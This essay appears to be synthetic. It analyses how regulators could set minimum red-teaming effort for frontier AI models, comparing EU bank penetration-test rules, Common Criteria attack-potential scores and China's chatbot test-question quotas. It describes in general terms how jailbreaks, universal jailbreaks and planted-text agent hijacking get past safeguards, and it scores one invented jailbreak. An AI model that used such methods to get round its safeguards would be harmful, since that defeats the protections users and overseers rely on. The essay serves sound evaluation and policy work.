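# Measuring and mandating red-teaming effort for frontier AI models

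## Red-teaming and the ways its effort can be counted

Red-teaming is deliberately trying to make an AI model fail or misbehave before real attackers or accidents do. The practice borrows from cybersecurity, where owners hire attackers to probe their systems. Testers work by hand or with automated programs, and many exercises combine the two. Red-teaming has become a standard step before the release of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 2023 United States executive order, which defines red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI ...". The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses nearly the same words.

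The definition doesn't specify how much effort is required. An afternoon of structured testing by one engineer would meet it, and so would a year of work by a hundred specialists. A regulator also couldn't just look up what practitioners regard as normal. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a field without consensus on scope, structure or assessment criteria, and raises the worry that some exercises are more for show than for reducing risk.

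### Capabilities and safeguards

Red-teaming can mean two different tasks. One is to find out what a model can do, such as whether it could help a beginner plan a biological experiment that would otherwise need an expert. Testers often do this on a "helpful-only" version, which developers train to answer every request. The other is to find out whether the model's safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from giving harmful help, work.

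The meaning of "red-teaming" varies even within one company. Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, applied the term both to scientists who assessed the company's o1 models on biology protocols and to testers who got round the filters of its DALL-E image generator. A year later, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguished expert probing of capabilities from red-teaming, and used the second term only for stress tests of safeguards. A total of "red-team hours" can therefore include quite different kinds of work. For example, five hundred hours of chemists grading the answers of a helpful-only model do not test safeguards. It is also harder to decide how much testing is enough for safeguards, because an attack on them has no natural end, and a tester who has failed for a week may still succeed the next day.

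Developers usually layer several safeguards. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe a typical set: training the model to refuse, classifiers that screen requests and answers, identity checks, account bans, cash rewards for reporting vulnerabilities, and daily patches. A jailbreak is an input or method that gets the model to do what these measures should prevent, and a universal jailbreak is one that can be reused on different requests. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak strictly, as an automatic or trivially easy transformation that turns any question into one the model answers as if it had no safeguards. Other studies accept a method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, and each sets its own threshold for success.

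Red-teaming results are usually scored by attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers generally report this as the share of *goals* met, rather than the share of attacks that succeed. A goal is one harmful request, and the attacker may get many tries at it, so the number of tries can largely determine the score. If a model gives way with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1 percent and the 392 tries allowed in one published comparison, that chance is 98 percent.

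Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak at all, to an older Meta model, Llama 2 7B Chat. They took fifty answers to each at a setting that makes the output more random, and met 83 percent of the goals. An earlier study, with one try per request and a somewhat different way of judging success, had reported 31 percent. (Many of the requests were hardly harmful to begin with, so neither figure is a measure of danger.)

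### Six things a rule could specify

A law, standard or agreement can use any of at least six quantities to specify how much red-teaming is enough. All of them leave a record, but any of them can increase without a change in the testing itself.

| Quantity | What an inspector counts | Record that would prove it | How the figure can rise without better testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-hours | Hours worked, added up over all testers | Timesheets matched with system logs | Testers idle, or repeat one another's work |
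| Tester expertise | Qualifications, experience, past finds | CVs, earlier results, a skills trial | Experts in the wrong field join; seniors sign, juniors test |
| Independence | Testers outside the developer's control | Contracts, shareholdings, publication rights | The developer relabels dependent contractors as external |
| Access | Model versions, tools and information open to testers | Account permissions, usage logs | Testers get deep access but no time to use it |
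| Attack budget | Time, queries, computing power or money per attack | Query logs, invoices | Cheap repeats use up the allowance |
| Coverage | Share of listed risks, attack types and uses reached | Test plan matched with logs | The developer shortens the list, or runs one prompt per box |

Person-hours are the obvious unit, since human labour is much of what a manual exercise costs. There seems to be no standard amount in practice. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found engagements lasting from thirty minutes to two weeks. The value of an hour also varies. Clymer and colleagues warn that testers grow bored and stop looking for new attacks, and that testers who hold equity in the developer have a reason not to delay a launch. They propose paying contractors a bonus for the damage they do,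 paying outside bounty hunters only for requests fulfilled, and dropping contractors who perform much worse than their peers.

Automation makes red-teaming effort even harder to measure. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), a paper by the builders of an automated platform, describes a case study that ran 674 attacks and 7,727 trials against Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours. A rule that counts person-hours would give this work almost no credit, while one that counts attempts would rank it above months of manual work.

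Red-teaming requires two kinds of expertise. A tester must be able to get past the safeguards, and someone must be able to tell whether the model's answer is dangerous. A doctorate in virology is evidence of only the second skill. Clymer and colleagues want developers to pick contractors for their skill at evading safeguards, so that their results set an upper bound on what a novice attacker could do. Ahmad and colleagues add that people need to know more to judge a model's answers as those answers become more sophisticated.

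Outside testers can be more or less independent of the developer, and OpenAI's published terms for outside assessors are a borderline case. OpenAI offers all of them payment, which some decline, and never makes it contingent on the findings. The assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, for confidentiality and factual accuracy. A strict definition of independence requires a tester who does not depend on the developer financially or operationally and is free to reach its own conclusions. Whether a paid assessor under these terms meets that definition is arguable, and a rule that required only "external" testers would not resolve the question.

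More access does not always make red-teaming better. Ahmad and colleagues compare testing at four stages: an early model with no safeguards, one with some safeguards, one with the full set, and the system as the public uses it. Testing the early model reveals its raw capability but not whether the finished safeguards hold. Testing the public system covers everything, but only after users already have it. Access can also go deeper, up to the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Given the purpose of the test, Clymer and colleagues propose that red-teamers should have at least as much access, and know at least as much about the safeguards, as real attackers will.

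An attack budget limits the resources an attacker may use in a test. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) caps the number of strategies and the number of conversational turns per strategy, then measures how soon the first jailbreak occurs. This design responds to the objection that a success rate alone doesn't show how much effort an attack took. A budget can also describe the attacker's means and experience. Clymer and colleagues, for example, consider a novice who has less than $30,000 and little relevant experience but is willing to spend more than two weeks on the attempt.

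Coverage may be the quantity closest to what people want from red-teaming. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes it as a comprehensive view of a system's whole "harm surface". But measuring the share of risks covered requires a list of all risks, and whoever writes that list largely determines the result. Feffer and colleagues tested a related effect. They rewrote five sets of instructions from real exercises into 45 versions that named different harms more or less precisely, and gave each version to the same attacking program, for 22,500 attacks on five models. Very broad and very precise descriptions of the harm both produced more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Success rates were higher with instructions that included examples and lower with instructions that explicitly defined harm. Human testers might respond differently, since the attackers were programs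 working from texts written for people. Still, Feffer and colleagues seem right to conclude that coverage is "a design decision rather than a discovery", which makes a coverage figure hard to interpret without the instructions behind it.

### Fixing an effort, a procedure or a result

A rule can fix the *effort* that goes into red-teaming by requiring a certain number of hours, qualified testers, or weeks with the model. Regulators have two other options.

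A mandate can specify a procedure. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, is a good example, though it is advice and not law. It sets out five steps for developers: state what their safeguards must prevent and whom they must stop, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether all this is sufficient. The evidence can come from red-teaming or from static tests, which run fixed sets of prompts. The steps don't set an amount of red-teaming, so a developer could complete them with forty hours of it or four thousand.

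Or they can specify a *result*. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* cites a scheme by Clymer and colleagues as one way to set thresholds on the measured strength of safeguards. In this scheme, experts write a set of harmful requests, and red-teamers try to get the model to fulfil them. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the requests fulfilled against the time spent, adding time for the account bans an attacker would face. A risk model then estimates harm by comparing those times with how long would-be attackers are willing to spend. If the estimated harm exceeds a threshold, the developer does not release the AI model.

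This scheme also uses hours, but as a measure of outcome rather than effort. It counts the time until a safeguard breaks, which describes the safeguard, whereas the hours on a timesheet describe the testers.

Requiring a fixed result, rather than an amount of effort, targets safety directly, but the parties must agree on which harms matter, which requests represent them, how to grade a partly useful answer, how patient attackers are, and how much expected harm is tolerable. Clymer and colleagues leave the tolerable level of expected harm as an unspecified variable, *T*. Two rival governments might need years to agree on a figure, if they could agree at all.

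An effort rule avoids these disputes. A regulator can write "500 hours" before the model exists, the developer can budget for it, and an inspector can check it without judging whether the model is safe. The rule has a further advantage for parties to an international agreement, because a record of hours need not contain any red-teaming findings, which Ahmad and colleagues note can themselves help people misuse a model. When a developer tests its own model against a required result, the easiest way to pass is to search lazily, and an effort rule removes that incentive.

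The rule has no direct link to safety. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which itself proposes counting red-team hours, concedes that "a highly tested model is not always safer" and claims only that an untested one is more uncertain. This supports requiring a minimum amount of testing, but not ranking models by their totals. Fixed amounts also become outdated. In tests by the AI Security Institute, the expert time needed to break safeguards rose from 10 minutes to over 7 hours, so a one-hour test that would once have found a vulnerability could now end long before finding one.

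### Two teams with 500 hours each

Suppose a law requires 500 person-hours of red-teaming before release. Two developers each hire five testers for 100 hours apiece, and both teams have the same credentials, contracts and access.

The first team collects 400 known jailbreak prompts, all on cyberattacks, and runs each of them 25 times. At three minutes an attempt, the 10,000 attempts take 500 hours. The first pass through the list takes 20 hours. The other 480 hours go to repeats, which add a little value because a prompt that works 1 percent of the time has about a 22 percent chance of working at least once in 25 tries. But they only test how the model handles prompts that its developer could have found and blocked beforehand. At the pace of the automated platform described above, all 10,000 attempts would take under four hours.

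The second team spends 20 hours learning how the safeguards react, and then 96 hours on each of five domains. When a filter stops a tester, the tester changes approach, and when the team finds a weakness in one domain, it tries the same weakness in the other four. The team makes perhaps 2,000 attempts.

Real attackers behave like the second team. NIST, the American standards agency, observes that they keep looking for new attacks and tailor their techniques to particular targets and defences. New attacks can succeed far more often than known ones. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, covers attacks in which planted text takes control of an AI agent. The strongest attack already known succeeded 11 percent of the time, while the strongest new one, which red-teamers developed for the test, succeeded 81 percent of the time.

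Both developers have complied with the law. If the first team finds nothing and the second finds three universal jailbreaks, the first developer has the better record, though its model may be the weaker of the two. Counting attempts favours the first team even more, since it made five times as many. Counting coverage favours the second team, which tested five domains to the first team's one, but the first team could match it by spreading its 400 old prompts over five domains, 80 to each. None of the six quantities measures whether the testers changed their approach after they failed. The full log of prompts and answers would show this, but someone would have to read it and judge the quality of the attacks, and a fixed number of hours was meant to avoid that kind of judgement.

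## Bank penetration tests and Common Criteria: effort written into security rules

Security regulators had to decide how much attack testing was enough long before AI developers did. European financial regulators require a test to last a set number of weeks, use testers with a certain level of experience, and include a minimum number of attack scenarios. Laboratories that certify products under Common Criteria, an international standard for IT security, instead rate what a successful attack required.

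### Twelve weeks inside a bank

In a penetration test, the owner of a computer system commissions an attack on it. In a threat-led test, the testers imitate groups that might attack the firm. European central banks built a framework for threat-led tests, TIBER-EU, and the EU then made the tests compulsory through its Digital Operational Resilience Act. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the details and covers systemically important banks, clearing houses, the largest payment companies and similar firms, unless the authority finds that a test isn't justified.

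The active attack must last at least 12 weeks, and longer if the size of the firm calls for it. The Commission derives this minimum from experience with TIBER-EU. Twelve weeks is 60 working days, three times the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice for AI gives as a guideline. The smallest external team allowed has three people, who would put in 1,440 person-hours at 40 hours a week, but the rules set only calendar time and don't require them to work full time. A slow pace also makes sense because the test runs on live systems and the bank's defenders don't know about it, so attackers in a hurry would presumably get caught.

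The rules require an external team to have a manager with at least five years in penetration testing and red-teaming, and at least two more testers with two years each. Between them they must have worked on at least five earlier assignments, and their firm must supply five references. In exceptional circumstances a bank may hire people who fall short, if it takes steps to reduce the added risk and records them. These requirements measure experience, which is easier to check than skill, and they don't include evidence that the earlier assignments found anything.

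A bank may use its own staff as testers if the authority approves. The internal team needs a lead and at least two others, all employed by the bank or its group's IT provider for the past 12 months. That should stop a bank from putting contractors on the payroll just for the test. The bank must still hire external testers for every third test, and a mixed team counts as internal. Even external testers would not be independent under a strict definition, since the bank selects and contracts with them. The authority can, however, block a choice that breaks the rules.

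Before the attack starts, a threat intelligence provider, always an outside company, typically spends about four weeks studying the bank and its likely attackers. The provider proposes scenarios, and the head of the bank's small control team, which runs the test in secret, picks at least three. At most one may be based on an imagined future threat. The bank also chooses which of its critical functions to include, but it must explain every omission, and the authority must approve the list. These rules make it harder for the bank to make its coverage look better by leaving functions out.

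At the end, the authority issues an attestation that must give the dates, the functions tested, whether the bank used internal testers, the length of the active attack in calendar days, and the documents the authority examined. It needn't mention any flaws; the findings go into separate reports and a repair plan. A bank whose testers broke in during the first week could therefore receive much the same attestation as one whose testers failed to break in over all twelve weeks.

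Besides setting the 12 weeks, the rules require the authority to take part in every phase and the testers to report to its test managers at least weekly. The testers' final report must list both the attack paths that worked and those that failed. In the earlier example of two teams, such a list would have shown that one team kept repeating old prompts. The European Commission gets this information by having officials follow each test and read its reports, which takes far more work than checking a timesheet.

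### Points for what an attack needed

Certification under Common Criteria starts with a document in which the developer states what the product must protect. A laboratory then looks for attacks that defeat this protection. It can give each attack an "attack potential", a score for the effort and resources the attack takes. The scoring method is in an annex to the Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), which has the same content as the standard ISO/IEC 18045:2022. The rules of the EU's certification scheme for IT products name this method (EUR-Lex, 2025).

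The evaluator scores five factors and adds up the points. The point values are from the 2022 edition and may change, because a newer edition was at the final-draft stage (ISO/IEC, 2025).

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; up to a week 1; up to two weeks 2; up to a month 4; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months; anything longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
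| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none: the attack is not feasible |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time runs from the first search for a weakness to the finished attack. A proficient attacker knows how products of this type behave, while an expert also knows the techniques for devising new attacks. Knowledge of the product is restricted if the developer shares it under a non-disclosure agreement, and critical if only a few individuals have it. The window of opportunity depends on how long the attacker needs access and how many samples of the product the attack uses up. It is rated easy if the attack needs less than a day and fewer than ten samples, and moderate if it needs less than a month and fewer than a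 hundred.

The total falls into one of five bands, which correspond to five levels of vulnerability assessment, here VAN.1 to VAN.5.

| Total | Attack potential needed | Levels the product still meets |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | VAN.1 and VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | VAN.1 to VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | VAN.1 to VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | All five |

The developer chooses which level to claim, and the product fails if even one successful attack scores too low. For example, a product claiming VAN.5 fails if an attack worth 21 points succeeds.

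The annex works through a simple case, a terminal that lets users log in with a pass number of four to six digits. An attacker who can make 60 guesses an hour needs about 42 hours on average to guess a four-digit number. A layman could do this with standard equipment and no inside knowledge, so the attack scores 1 point. (By the table, "easy" access should add a point of its own, which would make it 2. It makes no difference to the result, but it is a little worrying in the official example.)

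### Scoring an invented jailbreak

Suppose a developer promises that its chat model will not help anyone make a dangerous chemical, and a tester finds a universal jailbreak for such requests.

She takes three weeks to get from her first look at the model to a working jailbreak. Elapsed time between two weeks and a month scores 4. She devises a new attack, which requires an expert and scores 6. Her only information about the safeguards comes from the developer's public documents, which scores 0. The developer bans accounts that look suspicious, and she goes through twelve of them. If each account counts as one sample of the product, twelve accounts and three weeks of access make a moderate window of opportunity, which scores 4. She also writes a fairly extensive program to manage her attempts, which counts as specialised equipment and scores 4.

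The total is 18, in the Moderate band. The model could hold a certificate at VAN.3 but not at VAN.4.

If she knows no chemistry, she needs a chemist to tell her whether the answers are correct. The annex allows 8 points for "multiple experts" when distinct steps of an attack need expertise in strictly different fields. With 8 points instead of 6, the total is 20, the band is High, and the model meets VAN.4. The certificate therefore depends on whether checking the answers counts as a step of the attack, which is a matter of opinion.

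The score also depends on when and how somebody attacks. The table compares the tester's work with two easier routes to the same jailbreak. In one, a proficient person with a good automated tool finds it in six hours using four accounts. In the other, a layman copies it from a website.

| Factor | Expert finds it | Automated tool finds it | Layman copies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Three weeks: 4 | Six hours: 0 | Minutes: 0 |
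| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Moderate: 4 | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 18, Moderate | 8, Basic | 1, Basic |

The model and its safeguards are the same in all three columns, but once the jailbreak is public, breaking them scores the same number of points as guessing the pass number. The Common Criteria method allows for this in principle, since it recognises that equipment can replace time or expertise and that freely distributed tools can let unskilled people carry out an attack. But an evaluator can only score the attack routes that exist, or that she thinks of, at the time of the evaluation.

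Smartcard evaluators have a partial remedy. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), draft guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives one score for discovering an attack and another for somebody else repeating it with full instructions. Three weeks of discovery would earn 3 points for time, and a repeat in under an hour would earn none. If the discovery reveals a master key common to all the cards, repeating the attack earns no points under any factor. A published universal jailbreak is much like such a key. But ENISA adds the two scores together, so the product still gets credit for work that no later attacker has to do. For AI models, it would be better to report the two scores separately.

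### Hours behind the score

An attack potential score does not include the testers' own hours. This is the main difference from the bank rules, under which a team that finds nothing in 12 weeks has complied in full. Under Common Criteria, the result depends on the lowest-scoring successful attack that the laboratory finds. But, as with any rule that requires a particular result, a less thorough search makes it easier to pass.

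Certifiers therefore still need rules about effort. The Common Criteria method requires evaluators to search more thoroughly at higher levels. At VAN.1 they look through public sources for known weaknesses, and at VAN.4 and VAN.5 they must plan a methodical analysis of all the design evidence. ENISA advises that testing a new chip at VAN.5 should take about three person-months, and a laboratory that departs from this guidance must give the certification body its reasons. At 160 hours a month, three person-months is 480 hours, close to the 500 in the invented law.

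The effort evaluators spend also limits what the scores can mean. According to ENISA, an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a product, so the points for longer attacks come from extrapolation. The developer can challenge the result, and the certification body decides if the developer and evaluator can't agree. *Scheme Note 22* (2020), a draft from the Swedish certification body CSEC, says evaluators need not test for weaknesses that only a stronger attacker than the one the product is claimed to resist could exploit. A buyer therefore can't tell from a VAN.3 certificate how the product would do at VAN.5.

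A European standard combines the two approaches. iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) describes EN 17640, which defines evaluators' skill levels and estimates the work for each task, so that the length of an evaluation is known in advance. The standard also includes a way to calculate attack potential. An AI rule could similarly require a fixed amount of testing and a score for whatever the testers break.

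### More flaws or more paperwork

It is hard to say whether either regime finds more flaws than ordinary testing, because there seems to be no published comparison. The bank reports are confidential, and the attestations don't include flaw counts. The European Commission argues that conventional penetration tests often examine one system in isolation and miss how an attacker would move through a whole firm, including its people. This is a plausible case for broader tests, but it doesn't support choosing 12 weeks over 8 or 16.

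The paperwork is easier to document. Before the attestation, a bank and its contractors must produce a project charter, a scope document, an intelligence report, a test plan, reports from the attackers and the defenders, a summary and a repair plan. BAUER GROUP's *RTS (EU) 2025/1190*, a compliance guide, estimates that a typical test takes 9 to 14 months and costs €150,000 to €500,000. BAUER GROUP isn't subject to the tests and gives no basis for the figures, so they are rough at best. At least some of the paperwork is useful, because the attackers' report is where the failed attempts appear.

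ICCC (2026), the annual Common Criteria conference, advertised a workshop by describing certification as "where good products go to slow down", with rising costs and slipping timelines, though people who sell help with certification have a reason to exaggerate its difficulty. More fundamentally, the Common Criteria method itself says that its point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. It also says that several weaknesses, each hard to exploit alone, may together deserve a lower rating.

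### Applying the rules to AI models

Some of the bank rules would transfer to AI models quite well. Developers employ people and run programs to spot misuse and ban accounts. If these people know about a test, they may perform better than usual, and a covert test on the live service would avoid this problem. The bank rules also let the control team give stuck testers a "leg-up", which is information or access that lets them move on to the next stage. If a model has several layers of safeguards, the developer could switch off one layer for a tester who can't get past it, and so learn whether the layers behind it work. Otherwise, testers could use all their hours on a strong outer filter.

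The timetable for bank tests would work badly for frontier AI models. The interval between tests is three years, according to BAUER GROUP. After the attack ends, the defenders have up to 10 weeks to report, and the repair plan is due 8 weeks after the authority accepts the reports. A developer that changes its safeguards every month would have replaced the tested ones several times before the repair plan was due.

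Common Criteria certificates have the same problem with change. CSEC asks for a fresh search of public vulnerability databases if 30 days pass between the vulnerability assessment and the final report. Although 30 days is short by certification standards, it is long for a safeguard that gets daily patches. *ENISA AI and Cybersecurity* (Pascu, 2025) lists retraining and continuous learning among the challenges for certifying AI systems.

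A product's rating can become outdated even if the product never changes. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) applies a similar point scale to car electronics and finds that the state of attack knowledge alone can change the scores for time and expertise by up to 16 points. The medium and low bands on its scale are only 6 and 5 points wide, so a new publication could move an attack from one end of the scale to the other. GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), slides from an industry body for secure chips and devices, argues that for connected products, remote attacks matter more than physical ones, attacks that scale are catastrophic, and existing ratings hardly consider attacks in several parts. These concerns also apply to an AI model that millions of people use through the same interface.

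AI models also lack a clear specification to test against. A smartcard either gives up its key or doesn't, but a promise that a model will not help with dangerous chemistry is subject to the disputes over requests and grading already described. Such a promise also doesn't settle whether one harmful answer breaks it or only a universal jailbreak does. Speakers at a presentation listed by ICCC proposed a partial solution, a modular "protection profile" (a reusable set of security requirements for one type of product) for machine-learning systems. This could standardise the promises, though somebody would still have to grade the answers. The basic scoring model also leaves out luck, which determines whether a jailbreak that works once in a hundred tries succeeds on a given attempt.

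People in the field have been trying to adapt these scores to AI for a few years. In an earlier presentation, Pascu described a risk assessment of AI systems that used attack potential levels. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) applied other security scores, such as CVSS, a common scale for the severity of software flaws, to seven types of attack, including jailbreaks. Three language models assigned the scores without having to carry out the attacks, so the results are weak evidence about effort.

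The most direct proposal is ISO/IEC 25959, "Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology", an international standard in preparation. According to ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), the project won approval in 2025 with the support of eight national standards bodies. Another ICCC session, *Everything AI and Common Criteria*, is based on the concern that current evaluation methods might not fully capture the security of AI systems. If the new standard is to cover chat models, its editors will have to decide what counts as a "sample" of a hosted model, how to score an attack that a program finds overnight, and how long a rating stays valid after somebody publishes a jailbreak.

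## China: minimum numbers of test questions

China also sets minimum amounts of safety testing, measured in questions rather than weeks or points. Before launching a chatbot to the public, a provider is expected to write at least 3,000 test questions, test the model on random samples of them, and report how often it responds acceptably. This is closer to static testing than to red-teaming, because testers don't have to change their approach when the model refuses.

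### Filing before launch

The obligation comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which seven Chinese government bodies issued in July 2023. Article 17 covers services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. The lawyers 解 and 赵 (2023) explain in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that providers of such services must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities.

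TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, set out the assessment in a technical document, TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The State Administration for Market Regulation then issued a national standard with almost the same title, GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, which covers their own services.

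Filing works more like a licence than a notification. The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes the procedure. The provider gives the provincial internet regulator its assessment report, blocked keywords, test questions and two kinds of test account, one with the service's added content moderation and one without. The provincial regulator reviews the documents and runs its own safety tests. If the model fails, the provider must revise the documents or the model and apply again. If it passes, the national regulator does a second review and issues a filing number.

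The provider of an app that only calls an already filed model has to register the app, but doesn't have to submit an assessment report. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), providers had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 apps or functions by the end of October 2026. So more than two-fifths of the products on the regulator's lists rely on an assessment of the underlying model, even though an app's own instructions can change how that model behaves.

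### Three banks of questions

The assessment uses a list of 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert state power, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The other 14 include leaks of trade secrets, invasions of privacy, and wrong or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

The provider builds three banks of questions. The first tests whether the model's answers are free of these risks, the second tests whether it refuses questions it should refuse, and the third tests whether it answers questions it should answer. The table gives the minimum numbers of questions in the national standard.

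| Test | Size of bank | Minimum per category | Random sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 2,000 | 50 for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks; 20 for each of the other 14 | 1,000 for human review and 1,000 for automated review | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Refusing | 500 | 20 for each of the same 17 risks | 300 | Model refuses at least 95% |
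| Not over-refusing | 500 | 20 for each listed topic | 300 | Model refuses at most 5% |

The category minimums in the first bank add up to 1,130 questions, so the provider can choose the topics of the other 870.

A model that refused every question would pass the first refusal test but fail the second. The second test consists of questions the model should answer, on topics such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, which a cautious developer might otherwise block entirely.

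Providers should update the question banks at least once a month. The standard doesn't specify how many questions have to be new, so replacing one might be enough.

### Changes between 2024 and 2025

Most of the numbers are the same in both documents. TC260 asked for three samples of 1,000 answers, one each for human reviewers, keyword matching and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories). The national standard uses a single sample for the two automated checks. It also calls for the banks to cover every language the service supports and every type of output, including images, audio and video.

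Between the 2024 document and the national standard, the numbers changed less than their status. The 2024 document only recommended sizes for the banks, and missing them could not affect the overall result, but it required the samples of 1,000 and the pass marks. In the national standard, the 90 percent pass mark is the only figure from the table that appears in the main text. The others are in an appendix of reference methods, which the Chinese original, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), labels informative. The whole standard is also recommended rather than mandatory, as the "T" in GB/T indicates.

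This may matter less than it seems, because a provider still needs the regulator's approval to get a filing number. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* reports that a national enforcement campaign in 2025 targeted unfiled models, among other things. But the Georgetown University translators of the State Administration for Market Regulation's standard doubt that its stricter measures can be enforced, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

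Two other rules became looser. Under the 2024 document, a provider could assess itself or hire a third party, but an in-house report needed the signatures of the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal matters. The national standard has no such rule. Under the 2024 document, providers also had to take measures such as suspending service when a user entered prohibited content three times in a row or five times in a day. Providers now set the limit themselves, and a higher limit would give an attacker more attempts per account.

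### The sampling error of a pass rate

If reviewers accept 900 of a model's answers to 1,000 randomly drawn questions, the standard error of this 90 percent rate is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or 0.95 percentage points. The 95 percent margin is 1.96 times as large, about 1.9 points. If the bank is very large, the model's rate over the whole bank is probably between 88.1 and 91.9 percent. If the bank has only the minimum 2,000 questions, the sample is half of the bank, and the margin shrinks to about 1.3 points.

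This is precise enough to separate fairly similar models. With a large question bank, a model whose true rate is 88 percent would pass about 3 percent of the time, compared with about 17 percent for a model at 89 percent and about 99 percent for one at 92 percent. If the developer of the 89 percent model drew five samples and reported the best one, the chance of passing would rise to about 60 percent. Neither document limits the number of draws.

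The results for individual risks are much less precise. If a risk has 50 questions in a bank of 2,000, a sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. At a 90 percent pass rate, the margin of error on 25 questions is roughly 12 points. For a risk with 20 questions in the bank, the margin is roughly 19 points.

There is also no pass mark for any single risk. In a typical sample, a model could fail every question on four of the 50-question risks and still score 90 percent, if it made no other mistakes. The refusal test is stricter, allowing only 15 failures in 300 questions. But if a risk has the minimum 20 questions in a bank of 500, only about 12 of the 300 will cover it. A model that never refused to promote ethnic hatred could therefore pass both tests.

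The 90 percent mark is less lenient than it looks because it applies to the model's raw output, before the service's filters act on it. If a filter caught nine in ten of the bad answers, users would see a failure rate of 1 percent instead of 10.

### Attackers don't draw at random

The margin of 1.9 points applies only to questions drawn at random from the provider's bank. An attacker looks for questions that get bad answers, and a 90 percent pass mark allows 100 of those in every 1,000. Against a model that only just passes, someone who tried 20 questions at random would have an 88 percent chance of getting at least one bad answer (1 − 0.9^20), if the filters caught none. A real attacker would also rewrite the questions that didn't get a bad answer, which would probably raise the chance.

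The question banks needn't contain any jailbreaks. A model could score 99 percent on plain questions and still fail nearly all of them when a universal jailbreak is added. Even a perfect score would not rule this out, because finding no failures in a sample doesn't prove that none exist.

The national standard requires providers to monitor what users type for injection attacks, data theft and adversarial inputs. Its reference method for checking this is to read the provider's documentation and logs, with no requirement to attack the model.

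The provider also writes its own questions and the criteria for judging the answers. The standard sets no difficulty level for the questions, so 2,000 easy ones would meet the quota. It also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training and then testing it again. This is a sensible way to make a model safer, but the standard doesn't require the provider to keep the final test questions separate, so a provider could train its model on the same questions used to test it.

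### The case for counting questions

Providers can meet the minimum question counts with little work. At two minutes per answer, one person could review 1,000 safety answers and 600 refusal answers in about 53 hours, less than 4 percent of the time that a full-time team of three would spend on a European bank test. Writing the questions takes longer, but a provider can reuse most of them for its next model.

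The requirements are also the same for every provider, whether it is a large technology company or a start-up. Each works from the same list of risks and has to reach the same pass mark. Because developers don't write the list, they can't improve their coverage by leaving out a difficult risk, though they can still write weak questions about it.

The strongest argument for requiring a minimum number of test questions is that an inspector can repeat the test. The provincial regulator receives the questions and an account without the added moderation, so it can put the same questions to the model and compare the results with the provider's report. It couldn't check a record of testing hours this way. It can also add questions that the provider has never seen. If the model does much worse on these, the provider's questions were probably too easy or were in the training data.

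### Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

The 31 risks do not explicitly include weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over an AI system. The closest entries are promotion of terrorism, endangering national security, endangering another person's health, and a general entry for other illegal content. A provider could include questions about nerve agents or malware under one of these, but it could also fill the bank without any, whereas it is expected to write at least 50 questions about discrimination by occupation.

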